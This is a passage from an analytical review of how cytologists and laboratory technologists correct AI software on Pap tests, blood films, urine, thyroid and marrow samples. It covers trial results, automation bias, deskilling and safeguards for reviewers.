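The FDA's workload rule for Genius limits how fast cytologists can read. A slide read on the system counts as half a slide towards the American limit of 100 per day, so a cytologist may read up to 200 a day over at least eight hours, an average of one every 144 seconds. If she also reads the whole glass slide, the case counts as one and a half slides. At the final AICyte pace, she would read 200 slides in 43 minutes. But the cytologists in the trial were not working on it full time, so it did not test how well anyone reads the 200th slide of a day.

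### Genius in four laboratories

The same trial is the best evidence on how Genius changes diagnoses, but results differed greatly between its four laboratories. Overall, sensitivity for HSIL or worse rose from 74.0 percent with the microscope to 81.5 percent with Genius, and specificity fell from 97.2 to 94.8 percent.

| Laboratory | Sensitivity, microscope | Sensitivity, Genius | Specificity, microscope | Specificity, Genius |
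|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 79.4% | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 77.5% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 83.8% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 86.7% | 96.8% | 93.5% |

Laboratory 3 produced nearly all the gain. Without it, sensitivity would have been 80.1 percent with the microscope and 80.7 percent with Genius. Its teams had been very reluctant to call a slide HSIL with the microscope, and they lost that reluctance with Genius. Laboratory 2, the best with the microscope, lost ten points with Genius (confidence interval 4 to 17 points), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The four laboratories' results were much closer together with Genius, as were those of Marzahl's experts when they corrected the same labels.

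The signal detection model used for the invented laboratory, which assumes normal distributions, suggests that with Genius the teams became readier to give a high grade but no better at telling more severe slides from less severe ones. Their d′ at the four cutoffs from ASC-US to HSIL was 2.71, 2.59, 2.71 and 2.55 with the microscope, and 2.73, 2.62, 2.74 and 2.52 with Genius. A laboratory could also make its teams readier to give high grades by instructing them to. The model is rough, but the same calculation for each laboratory at the HSIL cutoff shows no clear gain anywhere and a loss in laboratory 2. The case for Genius in this trial is therefore that teams may judge slides equally well in less time.

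The FDA summary also compares each Genius reading with the microscope reading of the same slide, which the Chinese reader trials did not do. In 143 of the 2,127 readings of abnormal slides, the team called the slide negative with the microscope but found an abnormality with Genius. In 110, the reverse happened. Genius therefore had a net gain of only 33 readings, although the result changed in 253.

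For HSIL slides, there were 22 gains and 22 losses. In 15 of the 22 losses, the team had called the slide HSIL or cancer under the microscope. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between two readings, but the trial had no repeat microscope reading to show how many. The summary also does not list the cells in each gallery, so readers cannot tell whether the software failed to show the abnormal cells or the team dismissed them.

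### Genius in daily work

Two reports come from ProPath, a large laboratory in Dallas, and both have Hologic staff among their authors. Murphy and colleagues found that cytologists averaged 65 seconds per slide with Genius and 133 with the older ThinPrep Imaging System. The cytologists and pathologists called 10.0 percent of the 1,500 slides ASC-US or worse with Genius and 6.3 percent with the older system. Of the 87 slides that the laboratory had originally diagnosed as abnormal, they found eight more with Genius than with the older system, a difference that could be chance. They also disagreed with 112 of the 1,402 original negative results when using Genius and 54 when using the older system.

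The reference diagnoses came from the laboratory's routine work, which at the time relied on the ThinPrep Imaging System, so they probably favoured the older system. Some of the 112 may have been real abnormalities that the first readers missed, but the study had no biopsies to distinguish these from false alarms.

*Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 512,177 cases from before and after the laboratory switched to Genius in August 2024.

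| Final diagnosis | Before Genius | After Genius | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory | 1.3% | 1.9% | +40% |
| Negative | 93.8% | 91.8% | −2% |
| ASC-US | 3.0% | 4.1% | +36% |
| LSIL | 1.3% | 1.7% | +25% |
| ASC-H or worse | 0.5% | 0.6% | +14% |

Weatherhead and colleagues describe the shift as better detection of disease, but there were 16 additional ASC-US results for each additional slide graded ASC-H or worse. Cytologists who became readier to call slides abnormal would produce the same pattern, and the FDA trial gives some support to this explanation. A change in the women who came for screening could also contribute, since this is a before-and-after comparison in one place. The researchers acknowledge that they had no biopsies and that some of the rise may reflect a learning period. In routine use, 6.4 percent of slides were called ASC-US or worse, well below the 10.0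 percent in the earlier comparison, which suggests that readers may call fewer slides abnormal as they gain experience.

The laboratory handled as many slides as before with fewer people. Each cytologist averaged 94.7 cases a day instead of 74.5, and results for the most serious slides came out 17 hours sooner. Some of the work shifted to pathologists, because a more sensitive first reading sends them more slides. Together they reviewed 145 cases a day instead of 106, and each pathologist's caseload almost doubled.

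Weatherhead and colleagues do not report how often reviewers overruled Genius, and in one sense they could not, because Genius proposes no grade for the slide. The laboratory does have nearly as useful data from its senior cytologists, who reread 65,060 of the cases in full on glass as a quality check. Comparing the share of missed lesions in those rereadings before and after August 2024 would probably show whether the faster reading was safe, but the results are not reported. The safety of faster reading will soon concern many more women, since Quest Diagnostics is introducing Genius into its own cervical screening, according to its *Learn more about digital cytology*.

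### Slides that no person reads

Software saves the most time when it removes slides from the reading queue. The best test of this is still the Manchester trial, in which manual readers also read every slide that the machine had removed. According to Kitchener and colleagues, BD's FocalPoint system marked 22 percent of its slides "no further review", and these contained 3.1 percent of the CIN2+ lesions that doctors found. That is roughly ten lesions, if about half of the 707 in the paired arm were on FocalPoint slides. Women whose slides were marked this way were about one-ninth as likely to have a CIN2+ lesion as the other women screened with FocalPoint.

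Most of the missed lesions seem to have come from women already attending a colposcopy clinic, whose samples the researchers had added to increase the number of abnormal slides. Among routine screening samples, the share missed was below 1 percent. Kitchener and colleagues therefore thought "no further review" was worth considering, perhaps with a quick human check of the removed slides. Such a check would be hard to do well, because only about one slide in 500 would contain a lesion, and fewer in routine samples, and people's criterion for reporting a target becomes strict when targets are that rare.

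More recent software removes far more slides, and researchers have checked the removed slides less thoroughly.

| Study | Share of slides passed as normal | Who checked them | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchener and colleagues | 22% | Manual readers, all slides, with biopsy of women who tested positive | 3.1% of CIN2+ lesions |
| Bao and colleagues | about 95% | A panel, on a tenth of the slides | 0.9% abnormal; one CIN 3 |
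| Du and colleagues | 93% | Two cytologists together, all slides, no biopsies | 1.7% ASC-US or LSIL; no HSIL |

*AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists* (Du, Dai and colleagues, 2023) is the third study, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software, AICyte. They write that the software cleared nearly 70 percent of the slides, but it cleared 29,625 out of 31,753, which is 93 percent. The lower figure matches the share of all 43,057 slides scanned. The researchers used 5,000 of those for training, and about 6,300 others appear to have been dropped because the images were not good enough. In a working laboratory, a person would have to read the slides with poor images.

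Finding no HSIL among 29,625 cleared slides is impressive, and it means the true rate is at most about one in 10,000. But the software missed milder changes in 512 cleared slides that cytologists called abnormal. Even if all 2,128 slides it flagged were abnormal, it caught only 81 percent of the slides that cytologists would call ASC-US or worse, which is close to the 85 percent estimated for Hubei.

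The harm from missing an ASC-US slide depends on how many of these women have a lesion. Among the women in Hubei with an ASC-US result who had a biopsy, 5.1 percent had CIN2+. If the 496 ASC-US slides in Du's cleared group carried the same risk, about 25 lesions would go unnoticed until the next screening round. The real number is probably lower, because doctors tend to biopsy the women who worry them most and the software had rated these slides the least suspicious. But two cytologists can't determine the number by looking at the slides, and neither Du's study nor Zhao's followed all of the cleared women.

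### Reading without a person

Nitta and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the Tokyo company CYBO, go further and call their system autonomous. Their scanner compresses its layered images on a computer inside the machine (the "edge" in whole-slide edge tomography), and the software scores each slide by its count of abnormal cells. Scanning a slide takes about three minutes for ten layers and eight minutes for 40, so one machine running around the clock could handle at most about 480 slides a day at ten layers or 180 at 40. A laboratory as busy as the one in Dallas would need two machines at ten layers or five at 40.

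The researchers tested the system on 1,124 slides from a cancer hospital, two university hospitals and a community screening centre in Japan. The area under the curve for HSIL or worse was 0.91, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.89 at the four centres, with the cytologists' own diagnosis as the reference. Under the normal-distribution model, a system that catches 95 percent of HSIL slides would clear only about 54 percent of the others if its area were 0.89, and about 85 percent if it were 0.97. The area under the curve covers every cutoff, but an autonomous laboratory would have to choose one beforehand and accept the result on new slides.

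Nitta and colleagues also compared the software and cytologists against HPV test results, which were available for 814 slides. The software separated infected from uninfected women somewhat better than cytologists when any ASC-US result counted as positive, but worse when only LSIL or higher counted. At the cancer hospital, where the cytology and HPV tests used the same sample, it matched the cytologists at the LSIL threshold too. But 58 percent of these women had HPV, far more than in ordinary screening, and infection alone is a poor guide to which women need treatment.

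A trial of autonomous reading would need biopsies, a cutoff fixed in advance and a sample of women whom the system cleared but doctors examine anyway. Until such a trial is done, the study is better evidence for sorting slides by risk than for removing the cytologist. A practical advantage of the system's counting approach is that a cytologist can open the cells included in a count and check them.

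Software has come closer to replacing the reader in a narrower task. *Closing the Automation Gap* evaluates software for slides stained for two proteins, p16 and Ki-67, which laboratories use to decide which HPV-positive women need further examination. In one set of samples, the software reached 87.2 percent sensitivity and 57.8 percent specificity, against 89.9 and 52.6 percent for people reading the same stain. In another set, it did better on both measures (95.7 and 44.4 percent, against 89.4 and 35.0 percent). The stain highlights some of what a reader must judge by eye on a Pap slide, so these results do not apply to ordinary cytology.

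### Skill over time

Every form of correction assumes that the cytologist could do the job without the software. Evidence on whether she keeps that ability comes mainly from another field. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 they did without it afterwards.

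The fall of six points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was observational. The centres were also doing many more colonoscopies by then, and a busier doctor may find less for reasons unrelated to AI. Cytology is similar in that both jobs involve searching a large surface for something rare, and in both the software takes over the search. A cytologist who works from galleries still judges cells all day and may see more abnormal ones than before, so she could even get better at judging single cells. Her ability to search a whole slide is more at risk, and she needs it whenever she has to go back to the slide for an uncertain case.

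Studies of cytology training have not yet measured how well trainees who learn with AI perform without it. The trainees who scored higher with AI could use it during the test. A useful follow-up would test them without AI some months later and compare them with a group trained only on the microscope.

The laboratory in Dallas happens to have the two groups needed for such a comparison. Four of its newer cytologists now read only Pap tests, always with Genius, and their daily output has roughly doubled. Four senior colleagues still do the quality checks on glass and read other samples under the microscope. If the laboratory gave both groups the same glass slides once a year, without software, it could see whether the newer cytologists were losing the ability to search a slide, and it could do so before the seniors who now catch their misses retire.

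## Laboratory comparisons for blood, urine, thyroid and other samples

Researchers were already testing machines that sort blood cells in 2005, and technologists now routinely correct that sorting. A blood film is a drop of blood smeared on a slide and stained. An analyser, such as those made by CellaVision, photographs roughly 100 to 200 of the film's white cells, and software sorts the photographs into galleries by cell type, a step called pre-classification. In post-classification, a technologist looks through the galleries and moves misplaced cells. The report then gives the percentage of each type.

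Most studies compare the machine's initial classification, the technologist's corrected version and a manual count that someone else made at the microscope. This design can show whether correction brings the result closer to the manual count, but not whether the machine's classification influenced the technologist, because nobody classifies the same images without seeing the machine's answers.

### Blood films before and after correction

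Kowald, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *The Diagnostic Performance of the Cellavision DC-1 Digital Morphology Analyser*, ran 88 blood films from leukaemia patients through a small CellaVision analyser. Two laboratory medicine students corrected its classifications, and experienced scientists did the manual counts. Blasts are very immature cells. A blast that matures into a neutrophil, the most common white cell, passes through the promyelocyte, myelocyte and metamyelocyte stages, then becomes a band neutrophil, which is almost mature. The table uses the students' corrected classification as each cell's true type.

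| Cell type | Cells after correction | Share the machine had placed correctly | Correlation with manual count, before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature neutrophils | 1,015 | 98.2% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Lymphocytes | 2,427 | 86.6% | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Monocytes | 200 | 94.5% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Band neutrophils | 291 | 24.1% | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Metamyelocytes | 126 | 39.7% | 0.59 | 0.84 |
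| Myelocytes | 251 | 31.5% | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Promyelocytes | 98 | 15.3% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Blasts | 3,200 | 43.0% | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The students reclassified 2,753 of the 7,726 cells, or 36 percent. The largest group was 1,142 blasts that the machine had classified as lymphocytes, so one in three cells in the lymphocyte gallery was a blast. Correction raised the share of cells classified as blasts from 21 to 41 percent. Kowald and colleagues list a sensitivity of 86.4 percent for blasts, but this is the share of the machine's blast calls that the students confirmed. The machine had correctly classified only 43 percent of the blasts.

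Correction helped with nearly every cell type, though not with promyelocytes. However, the correlations do not show that the students overcounted blasts. On average, the machine reported about 11 percentage points fewer blasts than the manual count, and the students reported about 6 points more. The students may have overcorrected, or the scientists at the microscope may have been stricter about what they called a blast.

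The machine does much better on ordinary blood. *Performance evaluation and relevance of the CellaVision™ DM96 system in routine analysis*, a study of an early model, pooled 62,904 cells. The software left 2.6 percent of them unidentified, and a technologist then named those.

| Cell type | Correct before naming unidentified cells | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrophils | 95.6% | 98% |
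| Lymphocytes | 99% | 99% |
| Basophils | 80% | 83% |
| Immature granulocytes | 58% | 86% |
| Nucleated red cells | 56% | 82% |

Immature granulocytes are the three stages between blast and band neutrophil. The technologist identified 353 of them, which raised the share correctly classified by 28 percentage points, so the films must have held about 1,260. Roughly 180 were still in a wrong gallery. About two-thirds of the immature granulocytes that the machine failed to classify correctly were therefore in a gallery that someone had to sort by hand anyway.

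The Scopio analyser in *Evaluation of Scopio Labs X100 Full Field PBS* had no class for several kinds of lymphoma cell, and reviewers had to re-sort these cells by hand. Reviewers' corrections raised sensitivity by 7 percent on average. Atypical lymphocytes are also hard to classify even when the software has a class for them. In *Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification*, which had no correction step, the Mindray analyser found 93 percent of the reactive lymphocytes, which are enlarged by an infection, but 44 percent of the cells it gave that label were something else.

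### Why a few misplaced blasts matter

Suppose an analyser photographs 200 cells, and 120 of them are neutrophils. If it misclassifies four neutrophils as monocytes, the neutrophil count falls from 60 to 58 percent, which would not change the patient's treatment. If 42 of the 200 cells are blasts and it misclassifies four of them as lymphocytes, the blast count falls from 21 to 19 percent, which can change the diagnosis.

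According to *Putting the I in AML*, a 2026 review of AI in acute myeloid leukaemia, one of the two current classifications uses cutoffs of 10 and 20 percent blasts to separate myelodysplastic syndromes (marrow disorders that can turn into leukaemia), an intermediate category and acute leukaemia. The other, from the World Health Organization, has dropped the 20 percent cutoff for leukaemias defined by certain genetic changes but keeps it for the rest. The review also reports a kappa of only about 0.5 for agreement between people who count blasts manually.

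Blast counts also vary by chance. If 20 percent of a patient's cells are blasts, a 200-cell count with no sorting errors will give a figure between about 14 and 26 percent 95 percent of the time. Near a cutoff, counting more cells may therefore help as much as correcting the sorting. If only 1 percent of cells are blasts, a 100-cell sample will contain none 37 percent of the time, and correction cannot recover cells that the machine never photographed.

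A healthy adult normally has no blasts in the blood, so even one should prompt a closer look at the film, and it matters whether the machine files at least one correctly. If it misfiled blasts at random at the 57 percent rate seen in the leukaemia films, a film with five blasts would still have at least one in the right gallery 94 percent of the time, and a technologist who saw it would know to search the lymphocytes for more. But one patient's blasts tend to look alike, so all five could land in the same wrong gallery. Panozzo, Ramnarain and colleagues (2025), in *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory*, describe frequent misfiling of blasts as lymphocytes in acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, where the blasts come from the lymphocyte line.

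The limited evidence on whole films is reassuring. In a study summarised by Panozzo and colleagues, the early CellaVision model flagged blasts in all 34 patients with leukaemia or a myelodysplastic syndrome. Its blast counts agreed only moderately with manual counts until a technologist corrected them. The model was therefore more useful for detecting blasts than for counting them, at least in patients who already had a diagnosis.

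### Do technologists leave wrong sortings in place?

None of these comparisons measures how often a technologist overlooks a misplaced cell. In Kowald's cell-by-cell figures, the students' classification is the reference standard, so any blast they left among the lymphocytes counts as a lymphocyte. The manual count could reveal such errors, but a different person made it using different cells.

Panozzo and colleagues cite a large Danish study that compared neutrophil counts before and after technologists corrected the machine's classifications in 4,354 samples over four years. The median difference was 0.044 billion cells per litre, which is small compared with a normal count of roughly 2 to 7 billion. The uncorrected count identified 97.7 percent of the patients whose corrected count was too low. The researchers concluded that the uncorrected count performed well enough, and Panozzo and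 colleagues suggest that laboratories could release it as a preliminary result. That is probably right for neutrophils, because manual counts confirm that the machine classifies them well. But the comparison alone cannot distinguish good software from passive reviewers, because technologists who accepted everything the machine proposed would also produce a small difference.

The closest evidence that reviewers follow the machine comes from a Kansas City hospital that compared three months of microscope reading with three months of digital reading. Among films that the hospital's blood counter flagged for review, technologists reported blasts in 5.6 percent when they used microscopes and 20 percent when they read digitally. Cory Lundgren, who described the change, thinks the digital galleries helped people notice blasts that made up 1 percent of cells or less. This is plausible, since a gallery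 shows the few suspicious cells side by side.

But the machine also puts normal cells in the blast gallery, including 7.4 percent of the lymphocytes in Kowald's leukaemia films. At that rate, a technologist would have to reject about two false blasts in a film with 30 lymphocytes among its 100 cells, though lymphocytes in other patients may be easier to recognise. Accepting even some of these false blasts would raise the reported share considerably. The hospital could have distinguished the two explanations by testing the films newly reported as having blasts with immunophenotyping, which identifies cells by the proteins they carry. Lundgren raised a similar worry about schistocytes, fragments of red cells that can signal a dangerous clotting disorder. The machine's false-positive rate for them was 91.7 percent, and technologists who accepted some of these false labels could send patients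 for needless tests.

A blood laboratory could measure how often its technologists fail to correct misclassified cells by planting errors, as Marzahl and colleagues did with horse lung cells. Its staff would move a few known blasts into the lymphocyte gallery, count how many the technologists moved back, and have other technologists sort the same photographs without galleries.

### How much reviewers differ

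The value of a correction depends on who makes it, and accuracy on blood films varies widely between morphologists. In the Mindray study, 15 morphologists classified 19,174 cells unaided, and three senior experts set the reference standard. The morphologists' accuracy ranged from 84.8 to 97.6 percent. The software reached 96.0 percent, better than all but one of them.

A reviewer who moved every cell she disagreed with would replace the software's sorting with her own. On these figures, 14 of the 15 experts would have lowered the overall accuracy by doing so, and the weakest would have increased the errors from 772 to about 2,900. The software's advantage was smaller for the nine types of abnormal cell, where it was more accurate than ten of the 15. These results suggest that technologists should focus on the galleries where the software is weak and leave the mature neutrophils alone. Mindray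 employees helped to write the study, however. The researchers attribute some of the software's errors on atypical cells to its judging each cell alone, whereas the experts took the rest of the film into account.

Even experts disagree about some cell types. None of the 75 promyelocytes received the same label from all 15 morphologists and the software. For one cell whose granules hid its nucleus, the senior experts and nine morphologists chose myelocyte, while the software and the other six morphologists chose promyelocyte. In another study in Panozzo's review, five morphologists each counted cells in the same films, and the researchers compared their counts with a 400-cell reference. For promyelocytes, the squared correlation ranged from 0.02 for one morphologist to 0.95 for another. When people differ this much, moving a promyelocyte to the myelocyte gallery may be a matter of personal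 judgment, which probably explains part of the lack of improvement among Kowald's students.

In a survey, CellaVision users in the United States and Canada named less variation between observers as one of the system's main benefits. As with Marzahl's experts, some of that agreement may come from everyone starting with the same machine answer.

### Urine samples

Cytologists examine cells shed into urine for high-grade bladder cancer. They usually classify a sample under the Paris System as negative, atypical, suspicious or high-grade. Lajara, Cuda and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing urothelial carcinoma diagnosis with artificial intelligence–integrated urine cytology*, tested AIxURO, which marks suspicious and atypical cells on a digital slide, counts them and shows them in a gallery. A cytopathologist and two cytologists read 200 slides by microscope, then twice with the software, using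 images from a different scanner each time. They waited two weeks between rounds.

| | Microscope | AI, first scanner | AI, second scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious or high-grade, called negative (of 195 readings) | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Atypical, called negative (of 105) | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Negative, called atypical or worse (of 300) | 17 | 43 | 53 |
| Median time per slide | 104 seconds | 26 seconds | 29 seconds |

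The software nearly eliminated the serious misses, but readers raised two to three times as many false alarms, nearly all in the atypical category. Overall accuracy hardly changed (86.8 percent with the microscope and 85.3 percent with either scanner). Half of the slides were abnormal. The extra false alarms would matter more in a clinic where most samples are negative.

The reference for these figures was the agreed opinion of two cytopathologists. Lajara and colleagues excluded slides on which the two disagreed or their opinion conflicted with the laboratory's original diagnosis. This removed the most doubtful slides, where a reader's corrections matter most, and probably favoured conventional reading. Seventy-two of the patients also had a biopsy within three months. Against biopsy, sensitivity rose from 84.6 percent with the microscope to 92.0 and 93.2 percent with AI, and specificity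 fell from 59.3 percent to 55.6 and 50.0 percent.

Under the normal-distribution model, d′ fell from 2.4 to 2.1 when measured against the cytopathologists' opinion, but rose from about 1.25 to 1.5 when measured against biopsy. Some of the false alarms may therefore have been real disease that the cytopathologists had missed. The biopsy result is weak evidence, though, because only 18 of the 72 biopsies counted as negative (three of these showed low-grade cancer), and doctors do not choose patients for biopsy at random.

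Lajara and colleagues do not report the software's accuracy on its own, so we can't tell whether these readers did better than it. AIxURO gives cell counts and leaves the diagnosis to the reader, so the readers had no software diagnosis to override. Because the reading order was fixed, they had also seen each slide once or twice before the AI rounds. Six of the 12 authors work for AIxMed, which makes the software.

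### Thyroid needle samples

Thyroid needle samples have their own Bethesda System, with six categories. Category I means there are too few usable cells, II means benign, III and IV mean the result is uncertain, and VI means malignant.

Lou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Cytological Classification Diagnosis for Thyroid Nodules via Multimodal Model Deep Learning*, had five cytopathologists diagnose 149 slides with and without software called AI-TFNA. With the software, junior readers' accuracy rose from 73.8 to 81.7 percent, senior readers' accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points, and reading time roughly halved for both groups. Unlike the juniors in the cervical trials, those using AI-TFNA were more accurate than the software alone, which scored 75.2 percent.

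The published figures allow an estimate of how often junior readers corrected the software's errors. The confidence intervals are consistent with three juniors and two seniors, which would make 447 junior readings of 149 slides. The software was right on 112 slides and wrong on 37, which correspond to 336 and 111 junior readings. With AI, the juniors were right in 365 readings. They must therefore have corrected the software in at least 29 of the 111 readings where it was wrong, or 26 percent, plus one more for each correct software answer they rejected.

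The corrections may have helped partly because the software was weaker. At 75 percent accuracy, corrections help if the rescue rate is more than three times the override rate. For the software in the 2026 cervical trial, which had a sensitivity of 92 percent, the rescue rate had to be more than 11 times the override rate. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only 149 slides and Lou and colleagues do not name the reference standard when they report the reader test. Another test used tissue as the standard and found the software 96.5 percent accurate on 1,884 surgically removed nodules, but it left out the uncertain categories.

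Wang, Zheng and colleagues prospectively collected 537 samples for *Deep learning models for thyroid nodules diagnosis of fine-needle aspiration biopsy* (2024), a study of a system called ThyroPower. With AI, junior cytopathologists' specificity rose from 88.7 to 99.3 percent and their accuracy from 87.7 to 94.8 percent. Judging from the confidence intervals, about 275 samples were benign, so false alarms must have fallen from about 31 to two. Those 29 avoided false alarms account for most of the roughly 38 extra correct answers, so the AI helped mostly in clearing benign samples, the opposite of what happened with urine. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report the software's area under the curve (0.98) but no single accuracy figure to compare with the readers', so it is unclear whether the juniors improved on the software or simply adopted its answers.

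Some thyroid studies test an easier task than the one readers face in practice. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a reader test on selected image patches and warns that doing well on patches is not the same as being able to read a whole sample. Readers given patches don't have to search for the relevant cells, so such a test cannot detect errors in locating them. Lou and colleagues report that AI-TFNA made most of its mistakes on blurred images and on slides where a few atypical cells lay among many normal ones. The second kind of mistake may be harder for a reader to catch because, unlike blur, a few overlooked cells may give her no sign that anything is wrong.

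### Bone marrow and body fluids

Lung cytology has few studies of any kind, and *Pulmonary Cytology in Transformation* calls it under-represented. The lung studies that VandeHaar and colleagues review mostly test a classifier on image patches without a human reader. Bone marrow has better evidence on expert correction, but only from method comparisons.

*Assessment of the Performance of Siemens Scopio Digital Morphology* compared an analyser with the microscope on 334 marrow samples. Expert correction raised the correlation between the two from 0.78 to 0.93 for erythroblasts, the precursors of red cells, and from 0.55 to 0.78 for lymphocytes. But reviewers could not assess the abnormal cells in 13 samples from patients with acute leukaemia, because the smears were crowded, out of focus or unevenly spread. The blast comparison after correction used the other 321 samples, so it shows reviewers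 under favourable conditions and leaves out patients for whom the blast count mattered most.

The study also shows that a label can be correct but uninformative. In 15 samples of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, the machine classified most of the cancer cells as lymphocytes, which they are. A reviewer who checks only whether each cell is in the right gallery would find nothing to correct. To detect the leukaemia, she has to notice that there are too many lymphocytes.

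*Development of Machine‐Assisted, Human‐Centred Bone Marrow Cell Classification* describes a method in which an analyser built for blood films pre-sorted marrow cells and specialists compared them side by side on a large screen. The method worked for 657 of 683 samples over three and a half years, and its blast percentages were comparable to those from the microscope. The researchers believe that comparing cells across classes makes the sorting more accurate, but agreement with the microscope does not test this.

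For body fluids, Panozzo and colleagues cite a comparison of 177 samples. The machine sorted 90 percent of cells correctly in spinal fluid and 83 percent in abdominal fluid, and after correction its counts agreed closely with microscope counts. Results for sputum were poorer before correction, with a kappa of 0.61 for raised eosinophils, cells common in asthma, and 0.23 for raised neutrophils. Like the marrow studies, these comparisons measure how closely the final count matched another method, and they cannot detect anchoring or automation bias.

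### What makes correction work

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so any explanation of why correction works better on some samples is an inference from different studies. The samples differ in ways that plausibly matter:

| Sample | What the reviewer sees | Hardest distinction | Test that can settle doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood film | Every photographed white cell | Blast or lymphocyte; neighbouring stages | Immunophenotyping |
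| Bone marrow | Many cells from a crowded smear | Blast or other small cell | Immunophenotyping, genetic tests |
| Urine | Cells the software selects | Atypical or harmlessly altered | Cystoscopy and biopsy |
| Thyroid | Cells the software selects | Atypical or normal follicular cell | Gene tests, surgery |
| Pap test | 20 to 30 images from thousands of cells | ASC-US or normal | HPV test, then colposcopy |

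Blood films give the reviewer the clearest advantage because she can check about 100 cell photographs one by one, including any blast that the machine misclassified. In *Digital morphology analyzers in hematology*, a letter to which he brings an interest as CellaVision's director of scientific affairs, Bengtsson (2020) objects to a review that had described the analysers' "poor detection" of immature granulocytes. His distinction between detection and classification is still sound, because an analyser can find and display a cell that it then misclassifies. On a Pap slide, however, an abnormal cell that the software fails to select is lost among thousands of others.

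People can see a cell clearly and still misclassify it if its type is hard to recognise. Kowald's students used the same screen for every cell type, but correction raised the correlation for lymphocytes from 0.64 to 0.94 and left it at about 0.2 for promyelocytes. Rarity explains only part of this difference, because metamyelocytes were nearly as rare and their correlation after correction was 0.84.

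Whether a reviewer notices a misclassified cell also depends on which cells the software groups it with. A blast stands out among mature neutrophils, which have lobed nuclei, but is much easier to miss among lymphocytes, which have round nuclei like its own. Cells near the border between two types most need checking, but a gallery sorted by the software's best guess places them among cells that resemble them. Software could instead put doubtful cells in a separate gallery, as the early CellaVision model did with its unidentified cells.

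A quick second test helps mainly with false alarms. If a technologist mistakes a lymphocyte for a blast, immunophenotyping can reveal the error within a day or so, but if she misses a blast, the test might never be ordered. Laboratories with a cheap and harmless second test, such as blood laboratories, can therefore ask reviewers to flag doubtful cells freely. Doing so has greater drawbacks in urine cytology, where the next step may be cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a camera.

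Doctors often recommend gene tests for thyroid samples in the uncertain categories. Wang, Zheng and colleagues collected 186 samples of uncertain significance with known results for a mutation in the BRAF gene that is common in thyroid cancer. The software classified 39 of the 43 samples with the mutation as malignant. Lou and colleagues trained software to predict the mutation from the cell images. Adding this prediction corrected 285 of 548 slides that their system had wrongly put in category V, which means suspected cancer. But the prediction is based on the same images as the original classification, so it can repeat the same errors. The result of a laboratory DNA test could contradict both the software and the cytologist.

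## Safeguards and rules for reviewers

Few laboratories can check a cytology report against anything as independent as a DNA test, so for most samples they rely on routines that protect the reviewer's judgement or show afterwards where it failed. Researchers have tried some of these routines on cytologists, others are only recommended, and the law requires a few.

### Reading before the software's answer appears

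The cytologist records her own diagnosis before seeing the software's output, and can then revise her diagnosis. This order is meant to prevent anchoring and commission errors. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, recommends it because he expects people to examine advice more critically once they have committed to a view. Casu, chief medical officer of the pathology software company Elea.ai, cites no trial of the idea. He also misreports the 7 percent automation bias rate among Rosbach's pathologists as a share of their initially correct answers, when it was a share of all their estimates.

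Earlier sections described tests of having reviewers answer before they see the AI's output. The cytologists who used AI as a second reader were slightly more accurate than those who saw its output from the start, but took over four times as long. In veterinary radiology, people who answered first hardly ever changed their minds, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

A less time-consuming version would withhold the gallery on only a random sample of slides until the cytologist had read them unaided. If she read ten of her 200 daily slides this way, at three extra minutes each, the extra work would take half an hour a day. In a year of 250 working days, the laboratory would collect 2,500 pairs of unaided and aided readings, enough to estimate how often she abandons a correct answer on normal slides after seeing the software's results. At an abnormality rate of 4 percent, only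 about 100 of the pairs would come from abnormal slides.

### Kurita's replacement for the double check

Many laboratories have a second person check the first reader's slides. Kurita, Meguro and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing cervical cancer cytology screening via artificial intelligence innovation*, worry that two human checks can weaken each other. Each person may make less effort because someone else will also look, which psychologists call social loafing, and a second person who uses the same method may repeat the first one's oversight. They cite research on both effects but do not measure either in their own laboratory. Their solution is to give the first check to software:

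1. A scanner digitises the slide and a program cuts the image into tiles, which takes about four and a half minutes.
2. A model trained on 1,600 labelled tiles classes each tile as normal or abnormal, in about 11 seconds per slide.
3. The program counts the abnormal tiles, scales the count from 0 to 1 among the slides received that day, and ranks them. If scores are equal, younger women come first.
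4. The program marks slides that it cannot scan, or that yield fewer than 50 tiles, as inadequate.
5. The remaining human reader examines the high-ranking slides closely under the microscope. For low-ranking slides she mainly reviews the tiles that the software marked, and goes to the microscope if one looks abnormal.

Kurita and colleagues tested the ranking on 938 consecutive slides from one Japanese hospital, 93 of them abnormal. It placed 69 of the abnormal slides in the top half of their day's list and 86 in the top three-quarters, compared with about 47 and 70 for a random order. When the researchers ranked all 938 slides together, the bottom quarter contained seven abnormal slides, including two HSIL and one cancer of the gland cells. The software had marked one of the HSIL slides as inadequate, which might have led to a new sample.

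The researchers did not test the human check, and the design gives reasons to doubt that it works. The slides the software ranks too low tend to have few abnormal cells, and on these slides the reader sees only what the software marked. They used to get two full searches and now get none. The reader may also put in less effort when she shares the work with software, just as she might with a colleague.

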